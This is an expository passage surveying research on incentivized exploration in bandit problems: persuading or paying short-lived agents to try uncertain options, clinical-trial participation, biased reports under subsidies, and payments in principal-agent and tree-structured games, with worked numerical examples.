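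Compounding works well if agents are unsure about the new arm. If they have firm beliefs about both arms, even a trial will rarely show the new arm to be better, so the probability of exploring it grows very slowly. The number of agents needed for exploration therefore grows exponentially with the strength of their beliefs. Sellke and Slivkins proved that no incentive-compatible algorithm can avoid this. The number of arms usually matters less, since the number of agents needed typically grows only polynomially with it.

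After the initial phase, the planner runs Thompson sampling at full speed. Persuading agents therefore adds a fixed amount to regret, whereas running another algorithm inside hidden rounds multiplied it. But she must fix the date of the switch in advance. If she switched as soon as she had enough data, agents could infer from the timing what she had found. Sellke and Slivkins describe an algorithm that spends a long time on arm 2 only if it is good. An agent who is recommended arm 2 in a period when that algorithm would have moved on can infer that the arm is bad.

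### Arms that share information

These sample counts assume that trying one arm gives no information about another. *Geometry Meets Incentives* (Schiffer and Sellke, 2025) studies options that differ in d features, such as the mix of exercises in a training plan. Each option is a vector, and its expected reward is the inner product of that vector with an unknown vector of feature values, so one trial gives information about many other options.

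Earlier work by Sellke showed that Thompson sampling also becomes incentive compatible in this setting under mild conditions, but that collecting the initial data can take a number of rounds exponential in d. Schiffer and Sellke found that the number is only polynomial if the available options fill a ball. In the exponential case, the set of options has corners, and the option that looks best at first is a corner. It remains the best option after a little new information, so the agent keeps choosing it. On a ball, the best option points in the direction of the expected feature values, and any change in those values shifts it slightly.

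Their algorithm starts with a very small shift towards an unexplored direction and at least doubles it at each stage. In twenty dimensions, the first shift might be about one part in 3²⁰, or 3.5 billion, but 32 doublings would bring it to full size. The agents' prior must leave some chance that the unknown vector points in any given direction. The guarantee for the whole procedure, including the Thompson sampling that follows, is only approximate unless the options are well separated.

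### Agents who do not know their place in line

Kremer and colleagues remark that the planner can easily reach the first best if drivers don't know their place in the line. This helps even when the safer route is worth between 1 and 3, the case where no message worked. Suppose the planner sends the first driver down the safer route, the second down the riskier one and everyone else down the better one. A driver who hears "riskier" loses 2 on average if he is second. In each later position, the option to switch is worth 0.47 to him. If he thinks all positions are equally likely, he accepts if there are at least seven drivers, because with seven the five later positions are worth 5 × 0.47 = 2.35 in total, which exceeds the loss of 2.

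In *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration*, Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth (2026) use this uncertainty to drop most of the earlier assumptions. The planner doesn't need to know anything about the agents' beliefs, which may contradict each other, and rewards may drift slowly. She only needs an algorithm with low regret over every sufficiently long stretch of rounds.

The argument links regret to incentives. Suppose an agent believes he is equally likely to be anywhere in a stretch of L rounds, and the algorithm's average regret over that stretch is r. If he switches to another arm whenever he hears "arm 2", he gains at most about r, averaged over all rounds. If he expects to hear "arm 2" with probability α, he gains at most about r/α when he does hear it. It is therefore close to an equilibrium for everyone to obey when r is small compared with α. Each agent must believe that every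 arm has a reasonable chance of being clearly the best, since otherwise α could be tiny.

Agents have to be very uncertain about their place in the order for the guarantee to be useful. For the algorithm they use, r is of order √(TK log(TK))/L. With a million agents and two arms, the numerator is about 5,400, ignoring constant factors. An agent who knows his place to within 100,000 faces an average regret of about 0.05. If α is 0.2, he might gain as much as 0.27 by disobeying, on a scale from 0 to 1. This limit falls to about 0.03 only if he has no idea where he stands among the million. The guarantee therefore suits large platforms much better than small ones.

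### Agents who hear things elsewhere

Agents may also have information that the planner can't see, such as what a driver hears on the radio or a diner hears from friends. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, 2026) studies this case. In its main example, arm 1 is equally likely to be worth anything between 0 and 1, and arm 2 is worth 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. Each agent has a 50% chance of privately seeing all past results.

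The first agent takes arm 1. If it is worth more than 0.4, an agent who has seen its value will refuse arm 2. The planner can't tell which agents have seen it, so if she insists on advice that every agent would follow, she must recommend arm 1 forever. The average loss is 0.07 per round.

The planner can do better by accepting some refusals. She recommends arm 2 as Kremer and colleagues would and, because informed agents ignore her, repeats the recommendation until an uninformed agent accepts. If half the agents are uninformed, this doesn't take long. Only when the planner knows what the agents know does the revelation principle justify looking only at recommendations that everyone follows. If every agent sees all past results, the outcome is the same as under full disclosure, and no message helps.

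Outside information can also leave a later agent with no way to assign probabilities to what earlier agents heard and did. Chakarov and colleagues therefore assume only that an agent avoids dominated arms. An arm is dominated if some other arm is at least as good in every scenario the agent considers possible and better in at least one.

This assumption can be too weak for the planner to achieve anything. Suppose one of arms 1 and 2 is worth 0.5 and the other is worth 0, and agents have no idea which is which. Arm 3 is worth 0.25 or 0.55 with equal probability. An agent who always takes arm 3 never picks a dominated arm, because each of the others might be worth 0. If arm 3 turns out to be worth 0.25, the agents may stay with it forever. If agents instead followed any recommendation that is not dominated, the planner could send the second agent to arm 1 and learn the value of every arm.

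Small amounts of inertia can also make the planner fail. Chakarov and colleagues construct a case in which the planner succeeds with fully attentive agents but fails if agents don't switch for gains below some threshold, however small. These are worst-case results, and real agents with outside information may well be easier to persuade. Agents with different tastes may also do some exploration without being persuaded. Mansour and colleagues cite several papers in which agents see the full history and still learn well, although these papers assume a very diverse population.

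### A trial that patients want to join

A clinical trial fits the model's assumptions better than a navigation app does. Its organisers must fix the design in advance, and they normally hide interim results and treatment assignments from patients to avoid bias. Li and Slivkins (2022), in *Exploration and Incentivized Participation in Randomized Trials*, use this secrecy to make patients willing to take part.

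Patients decide only whether to join the trial and can't choose their treatment within it. The organisers want accurate estimates for every treatment rather than the most cures among participants, so they would ideally assign treatments with equal probability. A patient joins only if he expects to do at least as well in the trial as outside it.

Suppose an old treatment cures 50% of patients, and a new one cures either 70% or 20%, with equal probability. The new treatment cures 45% on average, so a trial that splits patients evenly between the two gives each patient a 47.5% chance of being cured. Patients would rather stay out of the trial and take the old treatment.

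Li and Slivkins start with a small warm-up trial, possibly with paid volunteers. In the main trial, each patient gets a random treatment with probability ε and otherwise the one that did better in the warm-up. If the warm-up always identified the better treatment, patients who got it would have a 60% chance of a cure, and patients would join as long as

0.6(1 − ε) + 0.475ε ≥ 0.5,

or ε ≤ 0.8. To allow for errors in the warm-up, Li and Slivkins use half of this, 0.4, so each patient has at least a 20% chance of getting either treatment.

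The organisers know these probabilities and can correct for them by giving more weight to results from the treatment a patient was less likely to get. The estimates remain valid even if cure rates change during the trial, contrary to what patients believe. With n treatments, Li and Slivkins bound the mean squared error of the estimates by 2B/(T − T₀), where T − T₀ is the number of patients in the main trial and B is n divided by the largest acceptable ε. Here B is 2.5, so with 10,000 patients in the main trial, the typical error is at most 2.2 percentage points, compared with a bound of 1.4 for an even split. No design that ignores new data for a substantial part of the trial can improve on their bound by more than a constant factor.

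In this example, the general formula for the size of the warm-up gives about 16,000 patients per treatment, more than in the whole main trial. That is sufficient, but far more than necessary. If doctors already know the old treatment's cure rate, trying the new one on ten patients would be more than enough, since 70% and 20% are easy to tell apart.

The organisers have to exclude the warm-up results from their final estimates, and the uneven assignment makes those estimates somewhat less precise. Whether the design is worthwhile depends on how many patients stay away because they prefer one of the treatments. Li and Slivkins acknowledge that others refuse for practical reasons or out of distrust, and that their design does nothing to keep patients in a trial once they have seen how their own treatment is working.

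## Paying short-lived agents to explore

The organisers of a clinical trial could also pay patients to take the less promising treatment. Payments work even where recommendations barely work. In an earlier example, a planner needed 94 million agents to hide a single trial of a new arm. Those agents expected 0.6 from the established arm and 0.5 from the new one, so any of them would have tried the new one for a payment of 0.1. Schiffer and Sellke note that payments can also avoid an exponentially long initial phase when options differ in many features, although regulation or ethics may rule payments out.

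When agents are short-lived and results are public, the principal has no private information she can use to influence their choices. The smallest subsidy that will get an agent to pull the arm she wants is the expected payoff of the arm that looks best minus the expected payoff of the arm she wants.

Suppose the funder in the running example relies on a succession of short-lived laboratories that share her tastes. The safe arm yields a flow of 1 and a good risky arm a flow of 2. At a belief of 0.4, the risky arm yields 0.8 on average, so a laboratory needs a subsidy of 0.2 to work on it. More generally, the subsidy is 1 − 2p at any belief p below 1/2. Work starts at a belief of 1/2, and the funder wants it to continue until the belief falls to 1/3. The subsidies then cost her 1/16 in expectation, expressed as a constant flow, and the work raises the laboratories' average payoff by 1/8.

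If she counts the subsidies as a cost on top of the payoff that the laboratories forgo, one more instant of exploration costs 2(1 − 2p), and the chance of a success is worth p. She should therefore stop when p falls to 0.4, after about four years instead of seven.

### What a budget can guarantee

Frazier, Kempe and colleagues (2014), in *Incentivizing exploration*, worked out how much of the optimal reward a principal can secure with a given budget. Let OPT be the expected discounted reward she would get by pulling the arms herself, a the share of OPT that she loses, and b her expected discounted payments divided by OPT. With a discount factor of γ, she can guarantee a pair (a, b) in every bandit problem of their type if

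√a + √b > √γ,

and she cannot if the sum is smaller than √γ. The table shows points on this frontier for γ = 0.9.

| Payments as a share of OPT | 0 | 1% | 10% | 22.5% | 40% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case loss as a share of OPT | 90% | 72% | 40% | 22.5% | 10% | 0 |

The first payments are by far the most effective. The last column describes the worst case. The funder does better in the running example, losing no reward and paying agents less than 6% of the optimal reward.

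To reach the frontier, the principal randomises in each period. With probability p she pays nothing and the agent pulls the arm he prefers. Otherwise she pays him just enough to pull the arm that a far-sighted policy would choose. Han, Kempe and Qiang (2015), in *Incentivizing Exploration with Heterogeneous Value of Money*, retell the argument in a more general setting. Let x be the expected reward of the arm the agent prefers and y that of the arm she wants. A paid pull costs her x − y, but an unpaid pull yields x − y more than a paid one. If she values a unit of money as much as k units of reward, her net gain per period is

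px + (1 − p)[y − k(x − y)],

which equals y when p = k(1 − p). The additional reward from the unpaid pulls then covers the cost of the paid ones.

She pays for this in delay, because the far-sighted policy advances only in paid periods. It is as if she ran the policy with a lower discount factor,

γ′ = (1 − p)γ / (1 − pγ),

so she should pay for the pulls that would be optimal under γ′. Frazier and colleagues proved that the optimal reward under γ′ is at least (1 − γ)²/(1 − γ′)² of OPT, and that no higher bound holds in general.

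When b = 10%, k = 2 and p = 2/3, γ′ is 0.75 and the optimal reward under γ′ is at least 16% of OPT. Each step of the policy lasts three periods on average, which multiplies its total value by (1 − γ′)/(1 − γ) = 2.5. Reward minus twice the payments is therefore at least 40% of OPT. If the payments are 10% of OPT, the reward is at least 60% of OPT, as in the table.

No policy can do better when the arms are what Frazier and colleagues call "diamonds in the rough". Suppose a known arm yields 0.1 per period and the supply of unknown arms is endless. Each unknown arm has a tiny probability 1/M of being a diamond, which yields 0.025M in every period, and otherwise yields nothing. Pulling an unknown arm yields only 0.025 on average today, but 0.25 once we include a diamond's later yields. Searching in every period until a diamond turns up is therefore worth 2.5 in total, while the known arm is worth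 1.

An agent needs 0.1 − 0.025 = 0.075 to search. A budget of 10% of OPT is worth 0.025 per period, so it pays for a search one third of the time. The total reward is then

(2/3 × 0.1 + 1/3 × 0.25) / (1 − 0.9) = 1.5,

which is 60% of OPT. The principal can't stretch the budget further by choosing her moments, because a failed search leaves her almost exactly where she was.

Agents may differ in how much they care about money. A professional photographer may insist on quality whatever the discount, while an amateur would try a camera with few reviews if it were slightly discounted. Han and colleagues show that a version of the randomised policy still gives the best possible guarantee when the principal knows only roughly how much each agent values money, provided the distribution of these values meets a certain condition. More precise information about the values never weakens the guarantee.

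The subsidies depend on the principal seeing which arm the agent pulled, but a funding agency, for example, may be unable to tell whether a result came from an ambitious plan or from luck. Han and colleagues prove that a principal who can base payments only on the reward can't get agents to pull the optimal arms. Bonuses for hidden effort avoided this problem only because the agent in those models had a single project to work on.

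### Subsidies and regret

When there is no prior or discounting, the principal aims to keep both total regret and total subsidies growing more slowly than the number of rounds, T. *Multi-armed Bandits with Compensation* (Wang and Huang, 2018) models agents who each choose the arm with the highest average past reward plus any subsidy. Regret and subsidies can arise in different rounds. In the paper's example, one arm yields 0.9 on average and the other 0.1, but the averages from the first twenty results happen to be reversed. If the principal pays nothing, the next agent takes the worse arm and regret rises by 0.8. She can get him to take the better arm by paying him 0.8, in which case the round adds no regret.

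Without subsidies, regret can grow in proportion to T. Suppose one arm succeeds 90% of the time and another 60%, and agents have tried each once. With probability 6%, the better arm failed and the worse one succeeded. The better arm's average is then 0 and the other's can never fall that low, so nobody tries the better arm again. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) finds that such failures are typical even when each agent makes several choices in a row, as a returning shopper or a user of an AI system does. These agents explore a little for their own benefit, but less than the group needs.

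Wang and Huang's principal can use UCB, which adds an allowance for uncertainty of √(2 log t / n) to the average reward of an arm pulled n times by time t. The arm UCB picks has an average reward below the highest average by at most its own allowance, so the subsidy never exceeds that allowance. An arm whose mean is Δ below the best gets at most about 8 log T / Δ² pulls, and the allowances over those pulls add up to at most about 8 log T / Δ. The best arm may also need subsidies if its early rewards are low, which doubles the bound to 16 log T / Δ for each inferior arm, plus a constant.

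For two arms that succeed 80% and 60% of the time, this bound is about 1,100 over a million rounds. If a success is worth a dollar, the principal pays about a tenth of a cent per round. No algorithm with comparably low regret can always pay much less, because it must try each inferior arm a number of times proportional to log T, and in some problems each trial requires a subsidy on the order of Δ. *Incentivizing Exploration in Linear Bandits under Information Gap* (2021) extends this lower bound to arms that share features, including cases where the principal and the agents see different features.

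The best arm may also depend on who is choosing. *Incentivising Exploration and Recommendations for Contextual Bandits with Payments* (Agrawal and Tulabandhula, 2020) shows that a web platform that pays its users to explore can keep regret growing more slowly than T, even when circumstances vary arbitrarily from one choice to the next. The paper also bounds the total payments.

### Reports that rise with the payment

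A customer who gets a discount may write a kinder review. *Incentivized Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandits under Reward Drift* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) cites several studies in which incentives raised customers' ratings. A subsidy could then make a poor arm look good, and later agents would keep choosing it even without being paid.

In their model, an agent who receives a subsidy x adds an unknown amount f(x) to his report. This bias is zero without a subsidy and rises by at most l for each additional unit of money. Nobody can separate the bias from the true reward.

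The danger is limited under UCB. The subsidy for an arm's n-th pull is at most √(2 log t / n), so the average bias over its first n pulls is at most 2l√(2 log t / n). This bound shrinks as fast as the allowance for uncertainty, so the bias works like a larger allowance, and agents still abandon a poor arm after enough pulls. The main term of the regret bound grows by a factor of (l + 1)², and that of the subsidy bound by a factor of l + 1. If each dollar of subsidy inflates a report by 50 cents, these factors are 2.25 and 1.5.

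Liu and colleagues also obtain growth of order log T for two other standard algorithms. Their analysis assumes that payments never make reports harsher, so it doesn't cover customers who take a discount as a sign of poor quality. *Incentivized Exploration of Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Chakraborty and Chen, 2024) extends the approach to arms whose rewards change over time.

These bounds add a term for every inferior arm, so they are of little use to a shop with millions of products. *Incentivized Lipschitz Bandits* (Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues, 2025) allows infinitely many arms and biased reports, but assumes that similar arms have similar average rewards. The arms might be points in a space of d dimensions. The principal lays a grid over this space and runs UCB with subsidies only on the grid points. If the grid is too coarse, it misses the best arms, and if it is too fine,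 she pays for too many trials. With the best spacing, regret and subsidies both grow like T^((d+1)/(d+2)), apart from logarithmic factors, which is T^(2/3) when the arms lie on a line (d = 1).

Their simulations with d = 1 and 20,000 rounds show how much the spacing matters.

| Arms on the grid | Regret | Subsidies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,774 | 52 |
| 17 | 223 | 45 |
| 100,000 | 6,663 | 3,822 |

The regret rate matches the best worst-case rate for a principal who pulls the arms herself. Some ordinary bandit algorithms refine the grid only around promising arms, which sometimes reduces regret. A principal who delegates could do the same, but Chakraborty and colleagues leave open whether this would reduce regret when reports are biased and whether subsidies would stay low.

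### Finding the smallest sufficient incentive

So far the principal could calculate the subsidy because she knew how agents compared the arms. But a shop often sees only what a customer buys, not how much he enjoys it. In a principal-agent bandit game, each arm gives the agent and the principal separate rewards, and the principal observes only the agent's choice and her own reward. The agent in this game stays for many rounds but still chooses as a short-lived agent would.

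Suppose brand A is worth 0.7 to a customer and earns the shop 0.2, while brand B is worth 0.4 to him and earns the shop 0.8. The shop should offer a discount of just over 0.3 on B, which leaves it with just under 0.5. In general, the principal's profit on an arm is her reward plus the agent's, minus what he would get from his favourite arm. That last amount is the same whichever arm she pays for, so she earns the most by paying for the arm with the highest joint reward.

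If the customer knows his own tastes, the shop can find the smallest sufficient discount by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. It offers 0.5 on B and he accepts, so the range is now 0 to 0.5. It then offers 0.25, which he refuses, and 0.375, which he accepts. After twenty offers, the shop knows the amount to within a millionth.

*Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (Liu and Ratliff, 2025) studies an agent who is still learning. When he refuses an offer and takes another arm, a good result there can raise the discount he needs next time, possibly to an amount outside the range the principal is searching. To guard against this, the paper's algorithm follows every refusal by repeating the last offer he accepted. If he refuses that as well, the search stops and the principal adds a margin to cover later changes in the agent's estimates.

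The principal also has to keep paying the agent to try arms she has already ruled out. If a customer has tried a poor brand only twice, one more purchase could change his opinion of it a lot. If that brand is his favourite alternative, the discount he needs to buy a different one could change a lot too. The algorithm therefore has him try the rejected arms a moderate number of times in each phase. To decide which arms to reject, the principal adds her own average reward from each remaining arm to the incentive on that arm. The agent then chooses the arm with the highest joint estimate, the sum of her average and his, so she learns which arm that is even though she can't see his estimates.

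The agent may also pick an arm at random, with a probability that falls roughly as 1/√t. A refusal is then unreliable evidence, so the principal repeats each search, tests the resulting incentives from lowest to highest, and rejects an arm only if the agent passes it over in most of several tests. Liu and Ratliff measure regret against a principal who always knows the smallest sufficient incentive. The table omits logarithmic factors and dependence on the number of arms.

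| Agent | Regret | For a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Learns and never explores | √T | 1,000 |
| Learns and sometimes explores | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Knows his average rewards and sometimes explores | √T | 1,000 |
| The same, earlier bound by Dogan and colleagues | T^(11/12) | 316,000 |

The first and third rates are nearly the best possible. Whether √T is also achievable in the second case is open.

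The thesis *Incentive Design for Adaptive Agents* considers a principal who wants an agent to choose one target action but knows nothing about his beliefs. If she has a fixed budget for each period, she should offer all of it for the target action and wait for him to choose it. If she instead has one budget to spread over all periods, no algorithm can guarantee good results.

All these searches rely on the agent not looking ahead. The customer in the example could refuse every discount on B below 0.59. The shop would still prefer selling B at that discount to selling A, and after forgoing a few good offers he would gain an additional 0.29 on every purchase. Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, limit such behaviour with a budget C, which caps the expected sum of squared differences between the agent's actions and his myopically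 best ones. In their model, the best rate the principal can achieve is of order

max{log T, min{C, T}}.

Limited manipulation therefore adds only limited regret, but if C grows in proportion to T, so does her regret. When she uses a fixed learning rule, a larger budget for manipulation can even lower her regret. *Learning to Lead* (2025) studies far-sighted agents with private information in a more general model of contracts.

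### Agents who pay other agents

An agent who accepts an incentive may delegate some of the work. *Online Decision-Making in Tree-Like Multi-Agent Games with Transfers* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2025) studies a tree of players in which each player's reward depends on her own action and on those of the players directly below her. In each round, she can offer to pay each of those players for taking an action she recommends. In the paper's example, a firm pays agents to train a model, and those agents pay others to collect the data.

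Suppose a funder pays a laboratory, which pays a subcontractor for data. The subcontractor gets 0.5 from routine work and 0.3 from careful work. The laboratory gets 0.6 from its routine line, regardless of the data. From its new line, it gets 0.4 if the subcontractor's work was careful and 0.1 if it was routine. The funder gets 0.9 if the laboratory works on the new line and 0.2 otherwise.

We can find the payments by starting at the bottom with the subcontractor, who needs 0.2 to work carefully. The new line is then worth 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to the laboratory, so the laboratory needs 0.4 to give up its routine line. The funder is willing to pay this because it leaves her with 0.5 instead of 0.2.

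| | Funder | Laboratory | Subcontractor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payments | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Smallest sufficient payments | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

No combination of actions has a higher total than 1.6. Scheid and colleagues prove that the smallest sufficient payments always lead to the highest total, although each player deals only with her direct neighbours. In this chain, the funder keeps the entire gain. Without payments, the group would lose 0.3 in every round, so its regret would grow in proportion to T.

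The players can also learn the payments, from the bottom up. Each player waits until those below her choose well most of the time, then uses binary search to find the smallest sufficient payment. She repeats each offer for a batch of rounds because a single refusal may be a mistake. She then adds a small bonus to make mistakes rarer and runs an ordinary bandit algorithm over all combinations of her own action and those of the players below her, deducting the payments from her rewards.

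Regret grows from each level of the tree to the one above. If an agent's regret is of order T^κ, his principal's regret can be at least of order T^((κ+1)/2), whatever she does. Scheid and colleagues limit this growth in tall trees by separating a player's errors in choosing actions from her overpayments and from the errors of those below her. They bound the regret of a player at level d, counting from the bottom, by a term of order T^(1−1/(2d²)).

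Average regret per round therefore approaches zero at every level, but very slowly near the top. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bound falls to 0.1 per round after 100 rounds for the subcontractor, 100 million for the laboratory and 10¹⁸ for the funder. These are worst-case bounds, so actual learning may be much faster, but they also assume that nobody manipulates the others.
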